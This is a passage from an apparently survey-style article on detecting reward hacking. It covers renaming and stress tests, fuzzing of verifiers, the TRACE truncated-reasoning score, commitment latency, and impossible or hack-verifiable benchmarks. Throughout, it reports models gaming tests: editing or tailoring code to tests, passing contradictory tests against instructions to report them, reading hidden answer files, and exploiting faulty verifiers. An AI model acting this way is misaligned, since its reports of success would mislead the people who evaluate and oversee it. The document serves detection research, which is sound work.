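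Models differ widely in how readily they copy a hack, which supports comparing them. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they hacked, then showed their code to other models as examples. After seeing ten submissions from one of these trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. An Anthropic model hacked least in one study and copied hacks most readily in the other, so a model's maker is a poor guide to which models will be clean. Some small models also copied almost nothing, perhaps because they were unable to reproduce the hack. Comparing a stronger model with them would reveal its hack, but would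 also flag every legitimate skill that the small models lack.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, each learning from the one before. On hard tasks, hacking often continued after the original source had left. In some chains of Gemini-3.1-Pro agents, hacking became more common, and the code included more frequent and more persuasive justifications for it. A reviewer who finds such a cluster would also have to avoid being persuaded by these justifications.

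Zhong and colleagues suggest comparing one model's behaviour across several benchmarks when every model exploits the same flaw in one of them. Exploiting that flaw should produce actions that are missing from the other benchmarks. Honest work also differs between benchmarks, so the reviewer will have more harmless differences to check. An agent that tailors its code to any tests it finds would look much the same on all the benchmarks.

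## Changing the task or the scoring and checking what survives

Comparing agents doesn't reveal an exploit that all of them use. A team can instead take a single agent, or even a single answer, and change something that should not matter. A real solution should still work after the change, but a reward that depended on a detail the change removed should disappear. Erasing the project history from Commit0 was one such change, and replacing a leaked hint with a wrong one is another.

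Programmers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, to test software whose correct output they do not know. For example, if all roads are two-way, the shortest route between two towns is equally long in both directions, so a route planner that gives two different lengths contains an error. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adapts metamorphic testing to agents. It compares final states because an agent can reach the same result through different actions. Two wordings of a request to book a meeting, for instance, should leave the same meeting in the calendar.

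### Renaming the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied the idea to logic puzzles. A model receives facts about some trains, their cars and their directions, and must write a short rule that explains the directions. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A model can also write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which only repeats the data.

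The usual verifier accepts both answers because it checks only that the answer gives every listed train the right direction. Comparing the answer with a reference rule would not solve the problem, since the same rule can be written in many ways. Isomorphic Perturbation Testing checks the answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the colours stay the same.

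| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it carries a red car | Passes | Passes |
| Train0 goes east, train1 goes west | Passes | Fails, because there is no train0 |

An answer that passes the first check and fails the second is a shortcut. The model answers only once, which avoids a common source of false alarms, chance variation between runs. If researchers reran the agent on the altered task, one that honestly succeeds 70% of the time would pass the original and fail the altered version 21% of the time by chance.

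Renaming also exposes answers that look like rules but only list the eastbound trains by the names of their cars. For one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has car0_1, or another named car, and so on up to car10_1.

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record cannot rule out a labelling in which such lists are correct. The renaming test rules out that labelling by using one outside fact, that the names in these puzzles are arbitrary.

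### Shortcuts in trained models

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles across 20 difficulty levels. They counted 40 shortcuts across all the models in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano alone produced 368. The table covers the 250 hardest puzzles, and its last column gives the combined total of shortcuts and real solutions.

| Model | Puzzles really solved | Shortcuts | Puzzles the usual verifier would accept |
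|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The usual verifier would therefore rank GPT-5-nano, which solved almost none of these puzzles, above GPT-5.

More reasoning increased the number of shortcuts. GPT-5-mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Over the same range, the share of all puzzles it really solved rose from about 55% to about 80%, so the extra reasoning added many more honest solutions than shortcuts.

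No model trained without RLVR took a shortcut, but neither did two OLMo-3 models trained with it. OLMo-3.1, which had a longer period of RLVR, took 13 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues had to presume which of OpenAI's models had been through RLVR.

A training experiment gives better evidence about what causes the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps. One copy's reward came from the usual verifier. Its scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, when the renamed score levelled off and the original score kept climbing. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. The other copy's reward came from the renamed puzzles, and its two scores stayed together throughout. With one run per verifier on one kind of puzzle, the experiment shows that a weak verifier can cause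 shortcuts but not how often.

The small gap in the second run also does not rule out reward hacking. Once the renaming check supplies the reward, training favours anything that passes it. A model could list the eastbound trains by their full descriptions instead of their names, such as "a short red car and a long blue car, or two yellow cars, or ...". That list would pass both checks without explaining what makes a train eastbound. Testing it on new trains would probably expose the problem, but this requires knowing which way the new trains should go.

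### Changing how an answer looks

Free text has no arbitrary names to swap, so researchers change the format or wording instead. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, test whether a language model acting as a judge is rewarding a response for its layout. They make five versions of the response with a different format, for example with bullet points turned into paragraphs, and five with different wording but the same format. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average drops in the judge's score after the two kinds of change, the suspicion score is

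$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a summary scores 8, its reformatted versions average 6, and its reworded versions average 7.5. The drops are 2 and 0.5, so $G$ is about 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.6, which the researchers chose using human labels, so the detector flags the summary.

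The formula is unreliable when a change raises the score. In one of the paper's examples of format exploitation, the drops are 0.31 and −0.12, which makes $G$ about 1.6, outside the stated range of 0 to 1. If rewording had raised the score by 0.4 instead of 0.12, $G$ would have been negative and the detector would not have flagged the response.

A high $G$ also does not show that the original score was too high. The summary might deserve its 8, and the judge might be too harsh on plain paragraphs. Akter and colleagues derive a lower bound on how far a flagged response's score exceeds its true quality, but their proof drops a term that is negative in this case. If every version had a true quality of 8, the bound would put the excess at 0.75 or more, when it is actually zero.

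The test set had 1,200 pairs of responses with human labels, and about 17% of the pairs involved gaming. The full detector caught 75% of the gaming cases, and 72% of its alarms were correct. But it also tracks how well the judge agrees with human scores, which a team without ground truth cannot do. Removing the format and wording tests lowered the F1 score modestly, from 0.734 to 0.694.

The paper gives higher figures for games and simulated robots, with 78.4% of alarms correct and 81.7% of hacks caught. These figures come from six detectors, some of which compare the proxy with the true reward. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for the same detectors. None of the six alters the task, so the figures are not evidence for stress tests.

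### When the change itself is wrong

Rewriting a response can accidentally change its meaning, so Akter and colleagues automatically check that the two versions are similar in meaning and that each implies the other. Human raters judged about 87% of a sample of rewritten responses equivalent to the originals. The detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean responses when the rewritten versions passed the checks and 18.3% when they failed. Stricter checks reduced false alarms to 3.1%, but the share of reward hacking caught fell from 79% to 71%.

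The verifier can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of mathematics checkers, which accepted between 54% and 95% of rewrites that were mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. A model that isn't reward hacking could lose its reward because someone changed 1/2 to 0.5, and an invariance test would then flag the model for the checker's mistake.

A stable score doesn't prove quality either. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Rephrasing solutions barely changed the scores of two such models. Attaching a solution to the wrong question should have changed the scores a great deal, but those from one of the two, a Qwen model, mostly stayed high. Stability on ordinary solutions also doesn't carry over to solutions produced by training. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that after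 a policy was trained against a process reward model, rephrasing its responses erased 43% of its gain in reward.

A team needs some changes that should leave the score the same and others that should lower it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tests its verifier both ways by altering known good sequences of actions so that they either remain valid or become invalid. A team also needs several kinds of change. *EST-PRM* (2026) applied changes that preserve correctness to 4,687 mathematical solutions and compared five reward models. Two were most sensitive to the position of steps and two to added steps, so a test with only one of these changes would have missed the main weakness of some models.

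### Two scores for the same response

Sometimes the scoring can change while the response stays the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search for identical or very similar code patches that had received different grades. If two identical patches have different grades, at least one grade is wrong, and this can be seen without a reference solution.

In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) score every response twice. Language models read and write text as numbered pieces called tokens, and each family of models has its own numbering. If a training system sends the policy's token numbers straight to a reward model with a different numbering, the reward model scores a different text from the one a user would read. In one experiment, Tian and colleagues trained a model this way. Its average reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 of a reference answer, and its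 responses ran to the maximum length.

Their second score, the canonical score, comes from turning the response into ordinary text and then into the reward model's own tokens. The evidence of hacking is the difference

$$D=R^{\text{obs}}-R^{\text{canon}},$$

where $R^{\text{obs}}$ is the score used in the deployed system. They prove that $R^{\text{obs}}$ alone cannot provide this evidence, with the same kind of argument that Moya and colleagues use for the training record. A response that scores 9 may have a canonical score of 9 too, or of 4 because it exploits the token numbering, and a detector that receives only the 9 cannot tell which. The argument holds for any distribution of scores and any size of difference, and clipping or averaging the observed scores does not help.

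A second score has its own blind spot. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of $D$ for clean and hacked responses. For any detector that uses only $D$,

$$P_0(\text{alarm})+P_1(\text{no alarm})\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If an exploit adds 5 points to both scores, $D$ does not change, the distance is zero, and the two error rates add up to at least 1. A detector that ignored the response and tossed a coin would do as well.

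This blind spot is a serious problem if the second scorer is another language model, because such judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Honest responses also have small differences between their two scores, so a detector needs an estimate of how large a difference is normal. Tian and colleagues estimate the usual difference and its spread from one set of trusted responses, then use a second set to choose a threshold. With 99 responses in the second set and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 95th smallest standardised difference. The standardised difference for a new honest response will exceed this threshold at most 5% of the time, provided the response comes from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Training changes the responses, so this guarantee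 weakens as training goes on.

Tian and colleagues use the difference to reduce a suspicious response's influence on training, and they don't report a detection rate. In the token experiment, the canonical score rose from 3.1 to 4.9, but they trained directly on that score, so the rise isn't much evidence for or against using the difference.

A second experiment, on medical questions, is more informative. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward using a written list of criteria, a Gemini model scored the same responses without the list, and a Claude model that played no part in training evaluated the result. The score Claude gave was 0.271 with ordinary training and 0.317 with the method. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude did not fell from 24.6% to 22.0%, so most of the disagreement remained. This experiment used a fixed threshold instead of one based on trusted responses.

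### Looking for accepted errors before training

All these tests require a response to examine, but a team can also test the verifier before training by giving it answers known to be wrong. This is possible even without a reference solution because wrong answers are often easy to produce. For example, a program that returns 7 for every input cannot be a correct sorting program.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) automates the search for exploits with fuzzing, a software-testing method that generates many awkward inputs. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic, small Python programs and tool calls (structured requests to other software), and paired each with a stricter verifier. The fuzzer changes answers in typical ways, such as adding a contradictory final answer, printing the expected output instead of returning it, or naming the wrong tool. An answer that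 the faulty verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects is a candidate exploit.

The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. A simple search that kept and modified high-scoring arithmetic answers reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted 15% of its answers. In a separate test with a fixed pool of answers, random trials found an exploit within two attempts 94% of the time.

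Fuzzing can also show which repairs reduce a verifier's errors. The faulty arithmetic verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it took the first number it found. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number accepted to 28. Adding a check for contradictions removed none of the remaining errors, but a tighter numerical tolerance removed all of them.

The strict verifiers accepted no wrong answers, but Ray cautions that they are only a proxy for ground truth. The tasks were small and artificial, and a strict verifier can share a mistake with the one under test. The two verifiers can also apply different rules. Math-Verify, a widely used checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, but all 10 contained the right value and lacked only a marked final answer. A low acceptance rate can also be misleading. The tool jsonschema rejected all 80 wrong tool calls,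 but it had failed to read any of them, so the test did not show how it handles their content.

Other teams have language models search for exploits. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a "hack agent" attacked the coding environments and the developers repaired the weaknesses it found, repeating this until it found no more. The agent discovered many exploits that the developers had not seen during training. The number of attempts affects the results. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified that Gupta and Joshi cite, the attacker's success rate was 28.5% with repeated attempts and 18.4% with a single attempt.

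Repairs can make tests so strict that they reject legitimate solutions. In the same audit, 62% of the new tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) therefore checks after each repair that a legitimate solution can still pass.

Searching for exploits before training cannot uncover every one that a model may discover. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) finds that cleaning up coding environments before training is insufficient, because models find shortcuts that are hard to anticipate as they improve. In one reinforcement learning experiment with the *Gaia2* verifier, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its messages, which led the judge to accept wrong results. The developers stopped this by adding a style check, but only after they had seen it happen.

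### Exploits that survive

Someone must decide in advance which changes preserve the task, and this is harder outside logic puzzles. Bullet points may help a reader, so removing them can make a response worse. Akter and colleagues suggest changing a simulator's physics slightly and treating a loss of reward as a sign that the policy was exploiting a bug. But a controller that exploits no bug but is tuned to one robot's weight may also fail when the weight changes.

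Other exploits survive because they don't depend on anything the evaluator changes. A coding agent that overwrites whatever tests it finds will still pass after someone renames every function and rewords the instructions. Running its program against a fresh copy of the tests would catch this, which is one reason the Beam developers graded patches in a separate environment.

The highway merge is even harder because the policy that parks cars on the ramp exploits the choice of average speed as the reward. Renaming the cars, shifting their starting positions or lengthening the ramp doesn't change that reward, so the policy would probably still produce a high average speed. Scoring the same runs by commute time would expose the policy, but commute time is the true reward that the team is missing.

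## Measuring how early a model can give the rewarded answer

If a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, a team can also test for reward hacking without altering the task, by measuring how much of that reasoning the model needs before it can give the rewarded answer. A model that has found the answer in its prompt can give it immediately, whatever it goes on to write, while one that works the answer out usually can't give it until it has done most of the reasoning.

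*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* turns this idea into a measurement, the TRACE score (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). The impossibility results still apply because the score uses the same model and verifier as training. The missing information comes from the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the task.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The method starts with a finished response. It cuts the written reasoning at some point and adds the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so the model has to answer immediately. The verifier then scores the forced answer. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and took the fraction that earned the reward. In programming, they generated one program at each cut and usually took the fraction of tests it passed. If $V(f)$ is the expected proxy reward when the model keeps a fraction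 $f$ of its reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{TRACE}=\int_0^1 V(f)\,df.$$

The rewards in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |

The trapezoid rule averages the rewards at the two ends of each interval and multiplies by the interval's width. This gives $0.25\times(0.85+0.95+1+1)=0.95$ for response A and $0.25\times(0+0.1+0.3+0.7)=0.275$ for response B. Both responses earn the full reward in the end, but the model could have earned most of response A's reward without writing any reasoning.

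The curve tracks reward, so the early answers don't have to match the final one. One model had learned that a faulty verifier accepted any negative number. When it was forced to answer at different points, it kept giving negative numbers, so its score was high whether or not it had settled on a particular number.

### Planted loopholes and counterfactual labels

To test the score, the researchers trained open models, including Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in environments that each had one of four loopholes.

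| Task | Leaked answer | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the question, as if it were the problem's number | Accepts any negative number |
| Programming | The prompt contains a correct program, with instructions not to use it and to admit any cheating | Accepts any program containing the word "else" |

They also trained models without loopholes, and called a model a hacking model once its reward exceeded that of its honest counterpart.

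The resulting reasoning can look ordinary. In one problem, a horse on a chessboard earns carrots and pays rent, and the prompt begins with "0", the correct answer. The trained model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, added a few sentences about whether the path was possible, and concluded that the maximum was 0. In another response, a model trained with the faulty verifier derived 22 and then answered −22.

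The labels come from counterfactual tests, which change the loophole and check whether the response still succeeds. For leaked answers, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model then failed, they labelled its original response a hack. This is stricter than removing the hint, because it also catches a model that could solve the problem but trusts the hint instead. For faulty verifiers, they repaired the fault and scored the same response again. Both tests can supply labels for an experiment where the loophole is known, but a team that is still looking for a loophole can't use them.

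The detector's threshold is the average TRACE score of the model before reinforcement learning. This choice assumes that the initial policy does not hack and that its average score reflects the normal amount of reasoning for the easiest problems. A trained model that needs even less reasoning on harder problems is therefore suspected of hacking.

### What the score detected

In the most favourable test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with leaked answers was given some problems with the leak and some without. The TRACE score identified the hacks with an F1 score near 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the model's reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In the equivalent programming test, the TRACE score reached about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. The researchers also trained models on data in which either about a quarter of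 the mathematics problems had leaked answers or half had a faulty verifier. In both cases, the score quickly rose above 0.8 once hacking began.

Two signals that take less compute, reasoning length and KL divergence from the starting model, did not distinguish hacking from honest training. Both changed in similar ways in the two runs, whereas the TRACE score stayed flat in the honest run and rose sharply in the hacking run. Under GRPO, a different training algorithm, the honest model's TRACE score fell. This is a harder case for KL divergence than the brevity rewards that Li and colleagues studied, because here both models were learning to earn more reward on similar problems.

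*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with the TRACE paper, reported weaker results for TRACE. Its F1 scores were about 60% on programming and on multiple-choice logic puzzles, and at most 53% early in mathematics training, before hacking had taken over. The later paper's own detector, which uses the model's gradients, reached about 80% on programming and the logic puzzles. These F1 scores are hard to interpret because 81% of responses were hacks by the end of the programming run, when flagging every response would score about 90%.

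Their experiment with filtering training data is easier to interpret. They took models that had begun to hack, used TRACE to discard suspicious responses, and trained the models further on the rest. In mathematics, true accuracy rose from 30.5% to 35.0%, compared with 32.0% when they discarded responses at random. In programming, it fell from 19.6% to 15.4%, compared with 15.9% for random discarding, so the score was of no practical use for cleaning the programming data.

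The original researchers also tried to find a loophole they pretended not to know about. They sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score alone and asked a language model to compare the problems in each. It correctly identified the answer disguised as a problem number, but not when a monitor's verdicts defined the groups. However, its instructions said that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts", which revealed most of what it was supposed to discover. The experiment shows that the clusters separated the leaked problems well enough for a reader to confirm a suspicion, which is easier than finding a loophole with no idea what to look for.

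### Replacing the reward with the model's own answer

The TRACE score needs a verifier to score each forced answer, and a deployed model may not have one. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, compare the forced answers with the model's own final answer instead. If $\hat a_t$ is the answer the model gives after the first $t$ tokens of its reasoning, the commitment curve is

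$$c(t)=\Pr(\hat a_t=a_{\text{final}}),$$

and the latency is the fraction of the reasoning needed before $c(t)$ first reaches 0.8. Suppose a model eventually answers 42. Forced to answer after 10%, 40% and 70% of its reasoning, it says 42 in one, two and four out of five attempts. Its latency is 0.7. A low latency is suspicious, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from the TRACE score.

Shen and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, once normally and once with the line "Hint: the answer is", followed by the correct number. The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. Latency separated the two sets of responses with an AUROC of 0.878, and the response without the hint had the higher latency in 43 of the 50 pairs. The average of $1-c(t)$ over the whole curve had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.904. Shen and colleagues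 had also expected honest reasoning to show visible backtracking, with commitment falling as the model revised its guesses, but a measure of this had an AUROC of 0.520, close to chance.

Wrong answers tend to settle late, so the measure might have been detecting errors. Shen and colleagues checked this using only the 40 problems that the model answered correctly both times, and the AUROC rose to 0.931. But the model could evidently solve those problems without help, so many of these responses might have passed a counterfactual test. The experiment therefore shows that latency can reveal an available answer, but not that the model needed that answer to succeed. Also, none of these models had learned to hack through training.

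Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested another measure that needs no verifier, this time on trained hacks as well as prompted ones. At each cut, they calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. This entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token. The measure requires no sampling and was about 15 times faster than TRACE. The table gives the range of AUROCs over three small models. The programming task was to work out what short programs do.

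| Shortcut | Mathematics, TRACE | Mathematics, entropy | Programming, TRACE | Programming, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hint, no hacking training | 0.70–0.81 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Answer placed in the prompt, after training | 0.88–0.95 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Faulty verifier, after training | 0.87–0.94 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.70–0.77 |

Both measures work well on mathematics after training but much less well on programming. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer answers in programming, which make it harder to estimate what the model has settled on.

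The choice of reference answer also matters. When the score was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer at each cut, one model's AUROC was 0.947 for mathematics answers placed in the prompt but only 0.100 with the faulty verifier. That verifier rewarded wrong answers, so a higher probability on the correct answer was a sign that the model was not hacking. Asking the same model whether its answer would pass was no better than guessing in any of the mathematics tests, because its stated confidence tended to be lower when it was taking a shortcut.

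Without the verifier, early commitment is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because a model can also settle early on an honest mistake. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that a model that reasons about pictures had settled on 33.8% of its wrong multiple-choice answers by the midpoint of its reasoning. A wrong answer that earns no reward cannot raise the TRACE score, but it does lower the latency. In forecasting, where nobody knows the right answer yet, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that an immediate forced answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of questions. A detector that flagged every early commitment would therefore flag most of the forecasts.

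### Is hacking easier than solving?

The TRACE paper tested its assumption by making the leaked answer harder to use. For example, the prompt contained 3×3+3 instead of 12, and other versions needed up to three steps of calculation. Models took longer to learn the exploit as the number of steps grew, but they eventually earned nearly the full reward in every version. Making an exploit more laborious therefore delays learning but does not prevent it if the reward is reliable.

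#### Problems that are easy anyway

An honest model also needs little reasoning if the problem is easy for it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, forced two large models to answer multiple-choice questions at different points in their reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, answers forced at the start of the reasoning usually matched the final ones. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, agreement with the final answers began near chance and improved gradually. In one family of models, the larger ones tended to reach their answers earlier. How early a model can answer therefore depends on how hard the problem is for that model, so a threshold that suits a small model may flag a large one for being good at the task.

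Even when reasoning is necessary, models differ in how early they settle on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence after which a model's confidence in its final answer jumps the most, excluding cases where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Gemma-4-26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. If the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at this point, a fraction $f$ of the way through the reasoning, the TRACE score is $1-f$. Ordinary reasoning would then score 0.77 to 0.87 for Gemma-4-26B and 0.32 to 0.57 for gpt-oss-20b, so each model needs its own baseline.

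Training can also raise a model's TRACE score without any hacking. Suppose a model finds the answer at the end of 300 tokens of reasoning, which gives a score near zero. After training, it does the same work and then adds 700 tokens of checking. The answer is now available after 30% of the reasoning, and the score is about 0.7. The TRACE paper suggests measuring this increase on clean problems and adjusting the threshold, but it does not test the adjustment. A team must also first find problems it knows to be clean.

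The extra text is not necessarily deceptive. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes when an answer becomes available from whether the written steps support it and whether they caused it. For instance, a model that writes a valid proof and then a long restatement would look as if it had decided early.

#### Guesses and memorised answers

A random guess on a four-option question earns the reward a quarter of the time with no reasoning. In the TRACE paper, models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their written reasoning, probably because they were guessing from the options. It is then hard to tell from timing alone whether a high score indicates an exploit or an easy question.

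Memory creates a similar ambiguity. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied correct answers that models reach without the derivation a problem is meant to test. Asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, one model got stuck on the forces, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. A model that remembers the shape could probably give it before any analysis, so its TRACE score would be high. But in a quiz about facts, remembering is the intended method, and an early version of the paper's judge flagged 75.5% of the answers to such questions. The TRACE score has the same problem because it measures when an answer is available, not how the model was supposed to get it.

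#### Exploits that take work

The opposite error, missing a hack, occurs when the exploit takes a lot of work. Another problem in the same study gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes whose product it was. The model estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested the odd numbers in that area and multiplied candidates until one sequence matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory the problem was meant to test. A model forced to answer before finishing such a search would fail, as would one halfway through an honest derivation. Ren and colleagues also found these shortcuts more often on harder problems, where a low TRACE score is least surprising.

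Reward hacking can also take a lot of effort. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, a model in a web-search test obtained the answer key after a search that used around 30 million tokens. Most of that search was honest work, so measuring effort as a fraction of the whole record would have made the final exploit look like the end of a long solution.

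Exploits that take more work are more likely to leave written traces, which helps monitors that read reasoning. In the experiment with calculated hints, the 72-billion-parameter monitor caught the use of more complex hints but missed the use of direct ones. The TRACE researchers did not report TRACE scores for the complex hints, so it remains unknown how quickly their method weakens as exploits become harder.

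#### Initial policies that already hack

The threshold, which is the initial policy's average score, fails if that policy already hacks. With the invented scores of 0.95 for a hack and 0.275 for honest work, an initial policy that never hacks averages 0.275. If it hacks on 30% of problems, the average rises to about 0.48, and a later hack that scores 0.45 goes undetected. This could realistically happen, since models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues used openly stated hints without being trained to. The TRACE paper proposes setting the threshold on a small set of problems believed to contain no loopholes, or using a percentile instead of the average. The first option requires a little of the ground truth that the method was supposed to do without.

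Penalising high scores during training could also undermine the measurement. The researchers expect, but did not test, that a model trained this way would learn to produce its exploit only after the full reasoning. A team that wants to keep using the score to detect reward hacking therefore has a reason to leave it out of the reward.

#### Models that write no reasoning

The method truncates a model's written reasoning, so it can't be used on a model that writes none. In the programming test with the faulty verifier, the smallest Qwen model learned to skip its reasoning and write only a program, and the researchers had to leave it out of the results. Treating an immediate answer as a score of 1 would flag that model, but it would also flag every honest model that answers directly. Some newer designs reason in internal numbers instead of words, which leaves no reasoning text to truncate. The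 policy that parks cars on the highway ramp produces no text either.

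## Building tasks in which an exploit is recorded with certainty

The methods so far look for signs of hacking in whatever an agent does. A task designer can instead make a certain result or action possible only through an exploit, and then watch for it. This also works for agents that write no reasoning. The designer needs to know only that the result or action requires an exploit, not the best way to do the task.

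### Tasks that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes programming tasks impossible by changing their tests to contradict the written specification. One task is to write a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have equally many even and odd digits. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct count is two (12 and 18), but the altered test requires three. A correct function fails this test, so any program that passes violates the specification, for instance by returning 3 for exactly those inputs.

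On such a task, the probability of a correct accepted response ($p_G$ in the earlier notation for the training record) is zero. Every accepted response is then a hack, so the acceptance rate $p$, which gives no information about hacking on an ordinary task, equals the hacking rate.

Each task has two impossible versions. The one-off version changes a single expected value in the tests. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects something else, so the tests also contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for 103 hard problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs from SWE-bench. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba attempted the altered tasks. The models could read and edit the tests, but had instructions not to change them and to stop and report any test that contradicted the specification.

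The certainty depends on the altered tests being impossible to pass without an exploit. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the known repair and an empty one against the altered tests, and removed tasks where either passed. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so its tasks did not get this check. GPT-5 passed three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9%), and a few faulty alterations could account for all three. Its pass rates on SWE-bench, 76% on the one-off tasks and 54% on the conflicting ones, are too high to explain that way.

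The exploit rate can depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions asked for a function that followed the specification and passed all the tests. These requests contradicted each other, so an agent that passed may have been trying to obey the second. But this can't fully explain the high rates, because both models also exceeded 85% without the request to pass the tests. On SWE-bench, looser wording raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

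Agents also hacked less when they were allowed to give up. By default, they had to keep trying after each failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the run by asking for human intervention, GPT-5's hacking rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero but also made the agents worse at the original tasks. Most of the few programs that still passed had been written to handle a wide range of unexpected tests. A pass therefore proves that the program violates the specification, but not that the agent intended to cheat.

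### Logging the forbidden action

In the second design, the agent can complete the task honestly, and the environment records any exploit directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this for 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. The agent plays through a wrapper, a program that handles every action and gives the agent a simulated file system. The designers plant hacks there. For each hack, they write a function $h(o,a)$ that equals 1 if taking action $a$ after observation $o$ triggers it and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to interpret the run.

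There are four kinds of planted hack. The table gives averages over 12 models.

| Planted hack | What the wrapper records | Games | Hack rate | Hack-free win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the opponent's prompt | Writing text that the opponent will receive | 8 | 3.8% | 45.5% |
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 13 | 12.7% | 61.1% |
| Reading the opponent's prompt | Reading a file with the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 46.0% |
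| Logical bug | Exploiting a flaw in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 55.8% |

One of the bugs lets the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi. Another makes Wordle accept short words and fill in the missing letters correctly.

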